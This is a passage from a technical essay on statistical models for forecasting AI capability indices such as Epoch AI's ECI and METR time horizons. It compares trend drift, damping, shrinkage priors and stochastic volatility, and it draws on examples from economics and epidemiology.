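The random walk with constant growth has two sources of forecast error, future shocks and an imperfect estimate of the growth rate. The local linear trend adds a third, because its growth rate keeps changing after the forecast is made.

Suppose that the forecast is for τ half-years ahead. A change in growth during the first half-year affects all τ gains, so it moves the final score by τ times its size. A change in the second affects τ − 1 gains, and so on down to the last, which affects only one. Each change has variance q, so together they contribute

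q(1² + 2² + … + τ²) = q·τ(τ+1)(2τ+1)/6

For long horizons this is close to qτ³/3, the same cube as in the continuous-time version. The current growth estimate has a variance P, which is 2.56 in March 2026, and contributes τ²P. The future shocks contribute 9τ. For the illustrative ECI settings, the variances are:

| Years ahead | From current growth estimate | From future drift | From shocks | Standard deviation | Standard deviation if q = 0 |
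|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 2.6 | 1 | 9 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 41 | 30 | 36 | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 164 | 204 | 72 | 21.0 | 11.9 |

Drift in the growth rate has little effect on a forecast six months ahead, but it raises the forecast's standard deviation from 7.3 points to 10.3 at two years. Part of this increase comes from future drift, and the rest comes from past drift, which makes the current growth rate harder to estimate. Future drift is the largest source of error at four years.

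The forecast for March 2028 is 182.4, with a 95% interval of 162 to 203. This is narrower than the interval of 153 to 206 from the random walk with constant growth, even though this model allows more to change, because the calculation treats the variances as known. The earlier interval used the Student t distribution and a shock variance estimated from the data, about 16 instead of 9. Lee and colleagues also treat the variances as known in their standard intervals, which contained the true infection rate too rarely on some days. A full analysis has to include the uncertainty about q and the shock variance, and that uncertainty is large with only six gains.

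The forecast also depends on q. Increasing q from 0 to 4 raises the central forecast from 177.8 to 185.6 and doubles the width of the interval. The standard deviation at q = 4 is 15 points.

### The link to exponential smoothing

The final growth estimate of 6.1 is a weighted average of the six gains and the starting guess. The latest gain gets 28% of the weight, and the earlier ones get 21%, 15%, 11%, 8% and 6%. The starting guess gets the remaining 11%.

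Exponential smoothing, a standard method in business forecasting, uses declining weights like these without first writing down a probability model. Holt's version for a series with a trend has two updating rules:

level = α·(new value) + (1 − α)·(previous level + previous growth)

growth = β·(change in level) + (1 − β)·(previous growth)

The forecaster chooses or estimates α and β, which lie between 0 and 1. On a long, evenly spaced series, the Kalman filter's weights converge to constant values and its updates become the same as Holt's. The ECI example assumes no measurement error, so it corresponds to α = 1, with β = 0.28.

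Software may list the same model under other names. According to NCSS's *Exponential Smoothing Trend*, a software manual, Holt's method is equivalent to an ARIMA(0,2,2) model, in which the change in a series' change depends on the latest random shock and the two before it. *Introduction to Dynamic Linear Models for Time Series Analysis* (2019) treats the local linear trend as a form of spline smoothing, which fits a flexible curve through noisy points. Two forecasters using different software may therefore be fitting the same model with different settings.

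For AI series, the full Kalman filter has advantages over fixed weights. It puts more weight on the first few observations, when little else is known, and it can handle uneven gaps between observations. The variances it calculates also give the prediction interval directly.

### Keeping growth within limits

A random walk does not tend to return to any particular value. With q = 1, the standard deviation of the growth rate ten years ahead is 4.7 points per half-year, around a central estimate of 6.1. The model therefore gives about a 10% chance that growth will be negative by then, although a record series cannot fall unless Epoch AI lowers old scores. It gives about the same chance that growth will exceed 12 points per half-year, about twice the current rate. Forecasters have two common ways to limit this spread.

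The first is to damp the trend, by multiplying growth by a number φ below 1 in each future period. The forecast τ periods ahead becomes

y + g(φ + φ² + … + φ^τ)

The gains shrink towards zero, and the total future gain cannot exceed gφ/(1 − φ). Long, Bergmeir and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Gibbs sampling for the local and global trend Bayesian exponential smoothing*, credit this damping to Gardner and McKenzie, who wanted more conservative forecasts at long horizons. There is good evidence for damping in other fields. *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* reports that damped trends beat undamped linear trends on a collection of 1,001 series, especially for long forecasts.

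*Trend methods*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, recommends keeping φ between 0.8 and 0.98. That range looks narrow, but it covers very different views of the future. Starting from the same ECI growth estimate of 6.1 points per half-year, it gives:

| φ per half-year | Forecast for March 2028 | Highest score ever reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 172 | 182 |
| 0.9 | 177 | 213 |
| 0.98 | 181 | 458 |
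| 1 (no damping) | 182 | no limit |

The forecast with the strongest damping already looks too low, because Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174, reported in November 2026, is above its value for March 2028. A single score from a later edition of the index is weak evidence, but it does show that choosing a conservative default can build in a strong assumption about slowing growth. The effect of φ also depends on the length of the period. A φ of 0.9 per half-year is 0.81 per year, so a forecaster who copies a setting from monthly or yearly data may apply far less or far more damping than intended.

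There are specific reasons to expect slower growth in AI, and they are more persuasive than a general preference for caution. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models time horizons as growing in proportion to training compute. In that model, under OpenAI's projection of its compute, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. But slower growth in compute would mean slower growth in capability, whereas damping assumes that growth eventually stops.

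A mean-reverting growth rate fits that argument better. It drifts at random but is also pulled towards a long-run average ḡ:

g(t) = ḡ + φ(g(t−1) − ḡ) + w(t)

The continuous-time form is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Over a gap Δ, the expected distance from the average is multiplied by e^(−θΔ), where θ measures the strength of the pull toward the average. *A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series* (2020) shows how to use this process for the speed of an animal whose position is recorded at irregular times. Speed corresponds to growth, and position corresponds to level. With φ = 0.9 and q = 1, the standard deviation of growth levels off at about 2.3 points per half-year as the forecast horizon lengthens. The variance of the level eventually grows in proportion to τ instead of τ³.

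The long-run average is hard to choose. METR's time horizons, for example, have grown by 2.86 a year on the log scale since 2024, 1.93 since 2023 and 1.29 since 2019. Suppose growth starts at 2.86 and closes half the gap to its long-run average each year. If the average is 1.29, the forecast rises from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025 to about 385 hours two years later. If it is 1.93, the forecast reaches about 690 hours. Extending the 2019 and 2024 trends without any reversion gave 70 and 1,600 hours, so reversion makes the forecast less extreme, but it still depends on the start date the forecaster uses to calculate the average.

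*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2019 as 162 to 223 days, which just misses the interval of 107 to 161 days since 2023. This suggests that the growth rate changed, but it doesn't settle the choice, because whether the rate will change back depends on what caused the faster growth.

### When a random walk is too loose

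Damping and mean reversion limit how far the growth rate can drift over many years, but they do little to limit short-run fluctuations, and a random walk allows many of them. The direction of a random walk in one period doesn't help predict its direction in the next, so under the model a growth rate that zigzags is as likely as one that climbs steadily in steps of the same size.

Epidemiologists have tested how much this matters. The effective reproduction number of a disease is the average number of people each newly infected person infects. It determines how fast cases grow, so it resembles the growth rate of an AI series. Researchers often assume that its logarithm follows a random walk. Sebastian and Minin (2025), in *Gaussian Process Priors with Markov Properties for Effective Reproduction Number Inference*, suspected that this assumption was too permissive. They fitted several models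 to each of 100 simulated outbreaks, for which they knew the true reproduction numbers.

| Model for the reproduction number | How often the 95% interval held the truth | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 99.4% | 0.45 |
| Mean-reverting | 99.3% | 0.46 |
| Integrated Brownian motion | 93.8% | 0.22 |

The random walk's intervals were about twice as wide as they needed to be. Pulling the reproduction number towards 1, where it tends to settle in practice, did not help, but using integrated Brownian motion, which makes the number change smoothly, did. In the local linear trend, the level is an integrated Brownian motion and growth is a plain one. Sebastian and Minin's version also smooths the reproduction number, which is its counterpart to growth.

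Those results are for estimates made in hindsight. Sebastian and Minin also ran a real-time test on one simulated outbreak, adding a week of data at a time and keeping only the latest estimate. In that test, the average 95% interval was 0.57 wide for the random walk and 0.50 for integrated Brownian motion. Assuming a smoother growth rate lets later data correct earlier estimates more effectively, but the latest estimate has no later data to correct it. The assumption therefore helps mostly with describing the past and only a little with forecasting.

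Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés made a similar choice in modeling the climate, but they let the acceleration of warming, rather than its rate, follow a random walk. Their model had the smallest errors in 16 of 20 comparisons on simulated temperatures. In some of the other four, the warming rate changed abruptly once, and a smooth model has to spread such a change over several years.

A smoother growth rate also makes long-range forecasts less certain, because a model that estimates acceleration also extrapolates it. The resulting variance in the level grows with the fifth power of the horizon instead of the third. In the ECI example, growth estimated in hindsight rises by about 0.4 points per half-year each half-year. If that rise continued, the forecast for March 2031 would be 241 instead of 219, and the extra 22 points would depend on an acceleration estimated from six gains.

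## Shrinkage priors on how much the growth rate may change

The local linear trend needs a value for q, the drift variance, and the ECI examples so far have mostly assumed that it is 1. Six half-yearly gains aren't enough to estimate q well. They are compatible with no drift, and with so much drift that data more than a year old hardly matter. A forecaster therefore has to add information from outside the series. A shrinkage prior adds the assumption that growth is nearly constant, which weakens only as evidence against it accumulates.

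### How little six gains reveal about drift

For any value of q, the Kalman filter predicts each gain before it arrives and gives the prediction a variance. If a gain differs from its prediction by v and the variance is F, its log-likelihood is −½(ln F + v²/F), apart from a constant. The six log-likelihoods add up to a score for that value of q, and a higher score means better predictions. The table uses the earlier settings, with a shock variance of 9 and a starting growth rate of 4 points per half-year with variance 4.

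| q | Log-likelihood | Growth in March 2026, points per half-year | Probability after equal prior weights | Probability after prior weights of 80, 15 and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11.90 | 5.0 | 25% | 72% |
| 1 | −11.45 | 6.1 | 40% | 21% |
| 9 | −11.58 | 7.2 | 35% | 6% |
| Average growth | | | 6.2 | 5.4 |

The data are only about 1.6 (e^0.45) times as likely under q = 1 as under q = 0, which is very weak evidence for q = 1. Yet the choice of q moves the growth estimate from 10 points a year to more than 14.

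The last two columns come from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each prior weight by the likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A forecaster with no preference among the three values gets an average growth rate of 6.2 points per half-year. One who starts 80% sure that growth is constant gets 5.4, because the prior pulls the average towards the constant-growth estimate of 5.0, an effect called shrinkage.

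Stronger evidence would outweigh the sceptical prior. If the data had been 100 times as likely under q = 9 as under q = 0, and 20 times as likely under q = 1 as under q = 0, the same prior weights would have given q = 9 a probability of 57%.

The prior affects the forecast's uncertainty more than its central value. For March 2028, equal weights give a forecast of 182.7 with a standard deviation of 14 points, and the sceptical weights give 179.3 with a standard deviation of 10.

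Nearly all the evidence for a large drift comes from the year to March 2025. Because the model with q = 9 gives large changes more probability, it predicts the gains of 9.7 and 8.3 better than constant growth does, but the gains of 1.1 and 5.1 worse. More data will help only slowly. For example, including the gain of 9.1 points to September 2026 would raise the preference for q = 1 over q = 0 from 1.6:1 to about 2.3:1.

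### The pile-up at zero

The usual way to estimate an unknown variance is maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the data most likely. This method works badly for q. A variance can't be negative, so if the growth rate happens to look a little steadier than average in a sample, the estimate is exactly zero. Statisticians call this the pile-up problem, because estimates from many samples pile up at zero even when the true q is positive.

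Stock and Watson (1998), in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, measured how often this happens in simulated series of 500 periods. They described the drift by λ, the length of the series times the ratio of √q to the standard deviation of the shocks. For the six ECI gains, whose shocks have a standard deviation of 3 points, λ is 6 × √q/3, or 2√q. Because the simulated series were long, the results are only a rough guide to a series of six gains.

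| q in the ECI example | λ | Zero estimates, starting growth estimated | Zero estimates, starting growth averaged over a very wide prior | Zero estimates, median-unbiased method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 96% | 66% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 57% | 43% |
| 9 | 6 | 56% | 28% | 19% |

Both middle columns use maximum likelihood and differ only in how they treat the growth rate before the first observation. On the ECI gains, that difference determines whether the estimate of q is zero. Estimating the starting growth and the shock variance along with q gives a q of exactly zero and growth of 10.7 points a year. Averaging over a very wide range of starting growth rates gives a q of about 13, a shock variance of only 3, and growth of 15 points a year. Even in the second case, the data are less than twice as likely under the best q as under a q of zero.

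Stock and Watson instead propose an estimator that is about as likely to be too high as too low. It starts with a statistical test for changing growth, such as one that compares the average gain before and after every possible date and keeps the largest difference, expressed as an F statistic. Simulations give the median of that statistic for each λ, and the estimate is the λ whose median matches the observed value. For example, the median is 4.85 when λ is 4 and 5.69 when λ is 5, so an observed value of 5.0 gives an estimate of about 4.2. If the observed value is below 3.2, the median for a series with constant growth, the estimate is zero.

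Stock and Watson applied the method to 195 quarters of growth in US output per person, from 1947 to 1995. None of their six tests rejected constant growth at the 10% level. The table gives the trend growth implied by four values of the standard deviation of its quarterly change.

| Standard deviation of quarterly change in annual growth | Source of the value | Trend growth 1947–1970, % a year | Trend growth 1970–1995, % a year |
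|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Maximum likelihood, starting growth estimated | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.04 | Maximum likelihood, very wide prior | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| 0.13 | Largest median-unbiased estimate | 2.16 | 1.47 |
| 0.62 | Top of its 90% interval | 2.43 | 1.23 |

The first form of maximum likelihood implies that American growth did not slow, while the largest median-unbiased estimate implies that trend growth fell by about 0.9 percentage points between the 1950s and the 1990s. We cannot tell which is right from almost fifty years of quarterly data, so three years of half-yearly ECI scores will not be enough to show whether AI progress has accelerated.

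For the ECI gains, the median-unbiased method gives a q of roughly 12 to 14, depending on how the forecaster calculates the variance of the gains, and its 90% interval includes zero. The method is also less efficient when drift is large. At a λ of 20, maximum likelihood with a very wide prior needs only 40% as many observations to be equally accurate. *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate* (Buncic, 2020) concludes that maximum likelihood is better unless the drift is very small, and that pile-up matters only to someone who must distinguish a tiny variance from zero. Forecasters with a short series often need to do this, because a tiny variance can have large effects many years ahead.

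Methods that avoid false zeros can also create false drift. The economists Holston, Laubach and Williams publish estimates, followed by central banks, of the "natural" interest rate, the rate consistent with full employment and stable inflation. They use the median-unbiased method to set the drift of one component. *On a Standard Method for Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* (Buncic, 2021) shows that they applied it to a wrongly specified model. Correcting this cut the standard deviation of the component's quarterly changes in US data from 0.150 to 0.004. The corrected estimates for the euro area, the United Kingdom and Canada are exactly zero. When Buncic simulated data in which the component did not drift, the original procedure still gave an estimate larger than the published one in up to 46% of samples.

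*An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (2017) proposes a least-squares method that does not suffer from pile-up. In its simulations, the method often overestimates small drifts, especially when the sample is small. A forecaster with six observations can therefore choose an estimator that tends to find no drift or one that tends to overestimate it, and using a prior at least makes that choice explicit.

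### A prior that allows constant growth

For decades, the customary prior for a variance was the inverse gamma distribution, mainly because it makes the calculations easy. Its density is proportional to

q^(−s−1) · e^(−S/q)

where the forecaster chooses s and S. As q approaches zero, the exponential term falls to zero faster than the power term rises, so the prior gives almost no probability to very small drifts. With s and S both equal to ½, the median of √q is 1.5 points per half-year, and the chance that √q is below 0.25 is only 0.006%. A forecaster who picks this prior because it looks vague has almost ruled out constant growth before seeing any data.

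Frühwirth-Schnatter and Wagner (2009), in *Stochastic model specification search for Gaussian and partial non-Gaussian state space models*, solved the problem by rewriting the model. In the notation used here, their version of the growth equation is

g(t) = g₀ + √q · z(t)

where g₀ is the starting growth rate and z is a standard random walk, which starts at zero and changes by a random amount with variance 1 in each period. This is the same model as before, because the changes in g still have variance q. But all the unknown parameters now appear in one equation. Given a path for z, each gain equals g₀ plus √q times z(t) plus a shock, which is an ordinary regression with two coefficients. The computer alternates between drawing a plausible path for z and drawing plausible values of g₀ and √q. Statisticians call this the non-centred form.

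A regression coefficient can be positive, negative or zero, so zero is no longer at the edge of the permitted range. Frühwirth-Schnatter and Wagner therefore let √q take either sign and give it a normal prior centred on zero. The sign has no meaning, since reversing the signs of both √q and z leaves the growth path unchanged. The estimated distribution of √q has two humps, one on each side of zero, if growth drifts, and a single hump at zero if growth is constant.

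If a normal prior on √q has the same median absolute value as the inverse gamma example, it gives a 9% chance that √q is within 0.25 of zero. Frühwirth-Schnatter and Wagner show that their prior also influences the result less than the inverse gamma prior does when the true variance is close to zero.

They also attach a yes-or-no indicator to each source of change, so that the calculation gives a probability that q is exactly zero. Such a prior is called a spike and slab, with the spike at zero and the slab spread over other values. An earlier set of slides, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Wagner's *Stochastic Model Specification Search for Gaussian and Non-Gaussian State Space Models* (2008), applies such indicators to monthly counts of children killed or injured as pedestrians in Linz, Austria, between 1987 and 2005. A law of October 1994 had given pedestrians more priority. When the model let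 the trend and the seasonal pattern drift, the effect of the law was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The indicators favoured a model in which nothing drifted, and the effect was clear once this unneeded flexibility was removed.

Their other example, 27 years of quarterly British coal consumption, is less reassuring. The probability that the growth rate drifted ranged from 62% to 98% across five priors, all meant to be fairly neutral. That series is far longer than any discussed here for AI.

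### A spike at zero and heavy tails

A narrow normal prior removes spurious drift but also suppresses real drift, while a wide one does neither. More recent priors combine a sharp peak at zero with heavy tails, which make large values much more probable than under a normal distribution. The peak pulls small, poorly supported drifts almost to zero, while the tails leave large, well-supported drifts nearly unchanged. Prior weights of 80, 15 and 5% on three values of q crudely approximate this kind of prior.

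The double gamma prior of Bitto and Frühwirth-Schnatter (2018), in *Achieving Shrinkage in a Time-Varying Parameter Model Framework*, keeps the normal prior on √q but makes its variance random:

√q ~ Normal(0, ξ²), with ξ² ~ Gamma(a, aκ²/2)

The average q under this prior is 2/κ², so κ² sets the strength of the shrinkage, while a sets the shape of the prior. When a is 1, the prior is the Bayesian lasso, an older and simpler method. The variance ξ² then has a 1% chance of being less than a hundredth of its average and almost no chance of exceeding ten times its average. When a is 0.1, those chances are 53% and 2%. The smaller a therefore makes both nearly constant growth and very large changes more likely, without changing the average q.

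The horseshoe prior has a similar purpose. It multiplies two scales, each with a half-Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. It is named for the U-shaped graph of how strongly it shrinks an estimate. In the standard case, it has a 20% chance of removing less than a tenth of the estimate and a 20% chance of removing more than nine-tenths, with intermediate amounts less likely. The triple gamma prior adds a further random layer to the double gamma, with one parameter for the spike and another for the tails. It includes the double gamma and the horseshoe as special cases.

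Economists developed these priors for models with many coefficients. Bitto and Frühwirth-Schnatter apply theirs to German share returns, using a model with 406 coefficients that could change over time, of which only a small fraction do. A global scale, shared by all the coefficients, captures how much change is typical. A local scale for each coefficient allows some to change much more than that. When most of the coefficients are constant, the estimated global scale falls, and the model shrinks drift in the others more strongly toward zero.

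A trend model for one AI series has only q, and perhaps a variance for shocks to the level, so it has no other coefficients from which to learn what is typical. With a single q, the global and local scales of a horseshoe prior enter only as a product, and the data can't separate them. The forecaster therefore has to choose the width of a horseshoe prior on the ECI's drift, as with an ordinary prior, and can't rely on it to find the right amount of shrinkage automatically. The horseshoe's heavy tail can widen long-range forecasts considerably, because six gains do little to rule out a large q.

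### Exact zeros and rare changes

Priors without a yes-or-no indicator make q small but never exactly zero, and small changes in growth accumulate. If √q is 0.2 points per half-year, which is far too little to detect in six gains, this drift alone adds a standard deviation of 10.7 points to the ECI forecast after ten years.

Huber, Koop and Onorante (2019), in *Inducing Sparsity and Shrinkage in Time-Varying Parameter Models*, therefore add a step that they call sparsification. They first estimate the model with a shrinkage prior, which produces thousands of plausible values for each coefficient. They then move every value towards zero by an amount that is larger for smaller coefficients, and set it to exactly zero if it would otherwise change sign. For √q the rule is

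new √q = √q − 1/(q · Σz²), or zero if this is negative

where Σz² is the sum of the squared values of z, and √q is taken as positive. Some draws then have constant growth and others have drift, so the forecast averages over both. The share of draws with a non-zero √q gives the probability of drift. They report that this step improved forecasts of economic data compared with shrinkage alone.

The rule needs care on a short series because its cut-off depends on the units. For a typical path of z over six half-years, Σz² is about 21, and the rule sets any √q below 0.36 to zero. With the ECI in points per half-year, the rule keeps q = 1. Dividing the data first by the shocks' standard deviation of 3 points is a reasonable way to make series comparable, but it raises the cut-off to about 1.1 points, so the rule sets q = 1 to zero on the same evidence.

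Setting q to zero also means that the growth rate never changes. Hauzenberger (2020), in *Flexible Mixture Priors for Large Time-varying Parameter Models*, calls this static sparsity and contrasts it with dynamic sparsity, in which a coefficient is constant most of the time and changes only in certain periods. Dynamic sparsity seems closer to AI, where a new method such as reasoning models may change the growth rate, which then stays constant for years.

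A simple prior of this kind gives each half-year a 90% chance of no change in growth and a 10% chance of a change with variance 10. The average variance is 1, the same as in the earlier examples with q = 1. But growth typically stays constant for several years and then shifts by about 3 points in a single half-year, whereas in those examples it shifts by about a point every half-year. A forecaster using this prior can ignore small fluctuations and still respond quickly to a large change.

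In Hauzenberger's more elaborate model, an indicator determines in each period whether a coefficient continues as a random walk or varies around a fixed value, and each case has its own variance. Kowal, Matteson and Ruppert (2019) instead extended the horseshoe by making the logarithm of the local scale depend partly on its value in the previous period, so small and large changes each tend to cluster in time. Unlike some explicit breakpoint models, neither approach requires the forecaster to fix the number of changes or their dates.

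However, we must now estimate from the data how often the growth rate changes as well as by how much. The simple prior gives a 10% chance of a change per half-year, and so a 53% chance of no change in three years. The ECI data can therefore hardly distinguish 10% from 5% or 20%. Hauzenberger warns that the prior on the indicators is quite influential even in his application to a large set of US economic data.

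### Choosing a prior for an AI series

Many people who have no opinion about q, the variance of the change in half-yearly growth, could say how much they expect the annual growth rate to change from one year to the next. The annual rate is twice the half-yearly rate, and a year contains two half-yearly changes, so the standard deviation of the yearly change is 2√(2q), or about 2.8√q. If q is 1, growth of 11 points a year could easily be 8 or 14 a year later. If q is 9, a typical change is 8.5 points, so a fall from 11 to 2.5 would be unremarkable. On this scale, q = 9 looks extreme, although its likelihood is close to that of q = 1.

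The table covers normal priors of three widths on the signed √q. In each row, the prior's standard deviation is the √q that corresponds to the yearly change in the first column. The shock variance and the prior on starting growth are unchanged.

| Yearly change in growth that sets the prior's width | Estimated growth, points a year | Forecast for March 2028 | Standard deviation of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
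| 1 point a year | 10.4 | 179 | 8 |
| 3 points a year | 11.9 | 182 | 11 |
| 10 points a year | 13.3 | 184 | 18 |

Across the three priors, the central forecasts differ by less than 6 points, but the standard deviation more than doubles. With the middle prior, the six observed gains raise the expected size of the yearly change only from 2.4 points to 2.7. The choice of prior therefore matters more than the data, and a forecast that reports only one row hides that choice. Publishing all three lets readers choose the row they find plausible.

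A forecaster can also learn about drift from other series. If ten independent AI series each gave the same weak evidence as the ECI, under which the best q is about 1.8 times as likely as zero, together they would favour drift by more than 300 to 1. A pooled model combines such evidence by drawing a separate √q for each series from a normal distribution with a shared width, the global scale, and estimating that width from all the series at once.

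The series must first be in comparable units. At about five ECI points per doubling of METR's time horizon, a change of 2.8 points a year in ECI growth would be about 0.4 a year on the natural log scale. A forecaster may still prefer to measure drift relative to average growth, since a change of 0.4 is proportionally larger for a series that grows slowly.

Independent series are harder to find. The ECI and METR's time horizons measure many of the same models, and reasoning models may have raised both at about the same time. If ten series all reflect the same acceleration, they provide little more evidence about how often growth changes than one series does. If they were perfect copies, the odds would remain 1.8 to 1. A pooled model that treats them as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty, so it should include a common component for changes that affect every series.

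Older technologies offer more independent evidence. In Farmer and Lafond's test, longer windows of past data gave better forecasts, which supports putting most of the prior probability on small changes in the growth rate. The result is weaker evidence against large changes, because the sample excluded technologies that had stalled and included none that improved as fast as METR's time horizons. A heavy-tailed prior concentrated near zero therefore fits this evidence better than a normal prior of any width.

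## Changing volatility and unequal measurement error

In the ECI examples so far, every half-year's shock has had the same variance, 9. This variance matters as much as the drift variance, because the larger it is, the less weight the Kalman filter gives to a surprising gain.

Take the gain of 9.7 points in the half-year to September 2024. The filter had predicted 2.1 points, with a growth variance of 3.9. How far the estimate should then have moved depends on the assumed size of that half-year's shock:

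| Standard deviation of the shock | Weight on the new gain | New growth estimate, points per half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 0.63 | 6.9 |
| 3 points | 0.30 | 4.4 |
| 6 points | 0.10 | 2.8 |

The amount of noise can vary because AI progress is more erratic in some periods than in others, or because testers measure some models more accurately than others. Forecasters have to estimate the first kind of variation from the series itself, but they can take the second from published intervals.

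### Shocks that change in size

A stochastic volatility model lets the size of the shocks follow its own random path:

shock(t) = e^(h(t)/2) · ε(t)

h(t) = μ + φ(h(t−1) − μ) + σ·η(t)

Here ε and η are independent standard normal variables. The variance of the shock is e^h, which is always positive. If φ is below 1, h keeps returning to its average, μ, and if φ is 1, h is a random walk. The parameter σ controls how fast volatility changes and, like q, needs a prior.

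Kim, Shephard and Chib (1998), in *Stochastic Volatility*, fitted this model to 946 daily changes in the pound–dollar exchange rate from 1981 to 1985. They estimated σ at 0.158 and φ at 0.978. With that value of φ, half of any unusual volatility fades in about 31 trading days.

Estimation is awkward because the volatility multiplies ε instead of being added to it. Squaring the shock and taking logs solves this:

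ln(shock²) = h + ln(ε²)

A Kalman filter can now estimate h by treating ln(ε²) as measurement error. That error is far from normal, with a mean of −1.27, a variance of 4.93 and a long lower tail. For example, ln(ε²) is 1.4 when ε is 2 but −4.6 when ε is 0.1. A filter that assumes normal errors therefore loses much of the information. Even when the variance is constant, estimating it by averaging the logs takes about 2.5 times as many observations as averaging the squares for the same precision. Kim and colleagues note that the method performs poorly in small samples.

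They instead approximate the distribution of ln(ε²) by a mixture of seven normal distributions, whose weights, means and variances they work out once and for all. The computer then repeats three steps thousands of times:

1. Given a path for h, draw which of the seven distributions each error came from.
2. Given those labels, every error is normal, so draw a whole new path for h with a Kalman smoother.
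3. Draw new values of μ, φ and σ that fit the path.

The fastest version of their method needed about 2,000 rounds, while an older method that updated the volatility one day at a time needed about 40,000. In an AI trend, nobody observes the shocks directly, so the computer also has to alternate between drawing the growth rate given the volatilities and drawing the volatilities given the growth rate.

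### Permanent and temporary shocks to inflation

*Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (Stock and Watson, 2007) contains the best-known use of this idea for a drifting trend. It models inflation as a trend plus a temporary shock, and only permanent shocks move the trend. Inflation is the growth rate of prices, so it corresponds to a half-yearly ECI gain, not to the ECI score. The trend then corresponds to the growth rate in the ECI example, the variance of the temporary shocks to the 9, and the variance of the permanent shocks to q. Unlike in the ECI example, both variances change over time, and their logarithms follow separate random walks.

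Almost all the estimated change in volatility was in the permanent shocks. Their standard deviation was about 0.5 percentage points until around 1970, nearly 1.5 from then until 1983, and below 0.2 by 2004. The best forecast therefore put a weight of more than 0.75 on the latest quarter's inflation in the 1970s but only about 0.15 by 2004, so the same surprise should have changed the forecast about five times as much in 1975 as in 2004.

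A forecaster of AI trends who sees a large surprise faces the same choice. The surprise deserves more weight than usual if the permanent shocks have become larger and less if the temporary ones have, but the forecaster can't tell which has happened from the surprise alone.

### The dispute over drifting coefficients

Economists argued about a closely related problem in 2001. Cogley and Sargent (2002), in *Evolving Post-World War II U.S. Inflation Dynamics*, predicted inflation, unemployment and interest rates from their own recent values, using a regression that let the coefficients drift but kept the typical size of the shocks fixed. They concluded that inflation became more persistent in the 1970s, meaning that shocks to it took longer to fade, and less persistent after 1980.

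In *Comment*, his published discussion of the paper, Stock objected that this confused persistence with volatility. For example, suppose each period's inflation is ρ times the previous period's plus a shock with variance s². Inflation's long-run variance is then s²/(1 − ρ²). Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 roughly quadruples that variance, and so does doubling the standard deviation of the shocks. A model that holds the size of the shocks constant can fit a decade of volatile inflation only by changing ρ.

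Stock's own estimates showed that inflation persistence was high and stable. He measured persistence over moving 12-year windows and found that its correlation with average inflation was only 0.035. But each window had 48 observations, and he conceded that the estimates were noisy. Christopher Sims, another critic, added that estimates using only the data available at each date drift even when the true coefficients are constant, as the ECI growth estimates did with q = 0.

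In *Drifts and Volatilities*, a 2003 draft of the paper they published in 2005, Cogley and Sargent accepted the criticism of their method and added stochastic volatility. The critics were right that the shocks had changed. For example, the standard deviation of shocks to unemployment fell by about 40% in the early 1980s. But much of the drift in the coefficients remained. Core inflation, their estimate of the rate to which inflation was tending, still rose from about 1.5% in the early 1960s to 8% in the late 1970s, then fell to around 3%. Persistence also rose and fell, even after they divided out the changes in variance, although the size of the increase was hard to estimate precisely.

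They also examined the tests that had failed to reject constant coefficients. On data simulated from their model, all but one had little power to detect the drift, so a failure to reject was weak evidence that the coefficients were constant. QuantEcon's online lecture *Drifts and Volatilities* includes code that refits the model.

Part of the disagreement was about whether persistence means how long a shock to the trend lasts or how much of inflation's movement such shocks account for. Stock and Watson found that these shocks lasted as long after 1984 as before, but accounted for much less of the movement.

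### A burst of releases

The two large gains in the ECI data in the year to March 2025 are ambiguous in the same way. An alternative model keeps growth constant but gives that year's shocks a variance of 25.

| | Drifting growth, constant volatility | Constant growth, one volatile year |
|---|---|---|
| Drift variance q | 1 | 0 |
| Shock variance | 9 | 25 in the year to March 2025, otherwise 9 |
| Log-likelihood | −11.45 | −11.44 |
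| Growth in March 2026, points a year | 12.2 | 8.5 |
| Forecast for March 2028 | 182 | 175 |

The two models fit the six gains equally well, but their forecasts differ by 7 points. The comparison unfairly favors the second model, because its volatile year was chosen after looking at the gains. Still, assuming constant volatility rules out the second model without testing it.

Later data can distinguish the two explanations. Gains should return to their old average after a burst of volatility but stay high after a rise in growth. The gain of 9.1 points in the half-year to September 2026 is about twice as likely under the faster-growth model as under the volatility model, which is weak evidence for faster growth.

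This mistake is easier to make with record series. Unlike inflation, a record can't fall, so erratic progress appears as long pauses and big jumps rather than as rises and falls, and a cluster of jumps looks like acceleration. More releases can also raise the record even if the models are no better. If ten equally good models come out instead of two, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected best score is about 2 points higher.

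### Errors of roughly known size

Epoch AI publishes an interval for most ECI scores. These are from the edition with models to December 2025, and the last column treats them as 90% intervals:

| Model | Interval | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 114.6 to 132.7 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 118.3 to 131.0 | 3.9 |
| o1-mini | 130.8 to 138.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 141.1 to 146.3 | 1.6 |
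| GPT-5 | none | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 151.5 to 158.4 | 2.1 |

The intervals have narrowed considerably since GPT-4, but not steadily. GPT-5 has no interval because it is one of the index's two anchors, so any error in its score is shifted onto the other models. Scores close to that anchor have the narrowest intervals. GPT-5.1's interval is 3.2 points wide, while GPT-5.2, released a month later with a higher score, has an interval 8 points wide. The intervals also change between editions, and GPT-4's is half as wide in the September 2026 edition.

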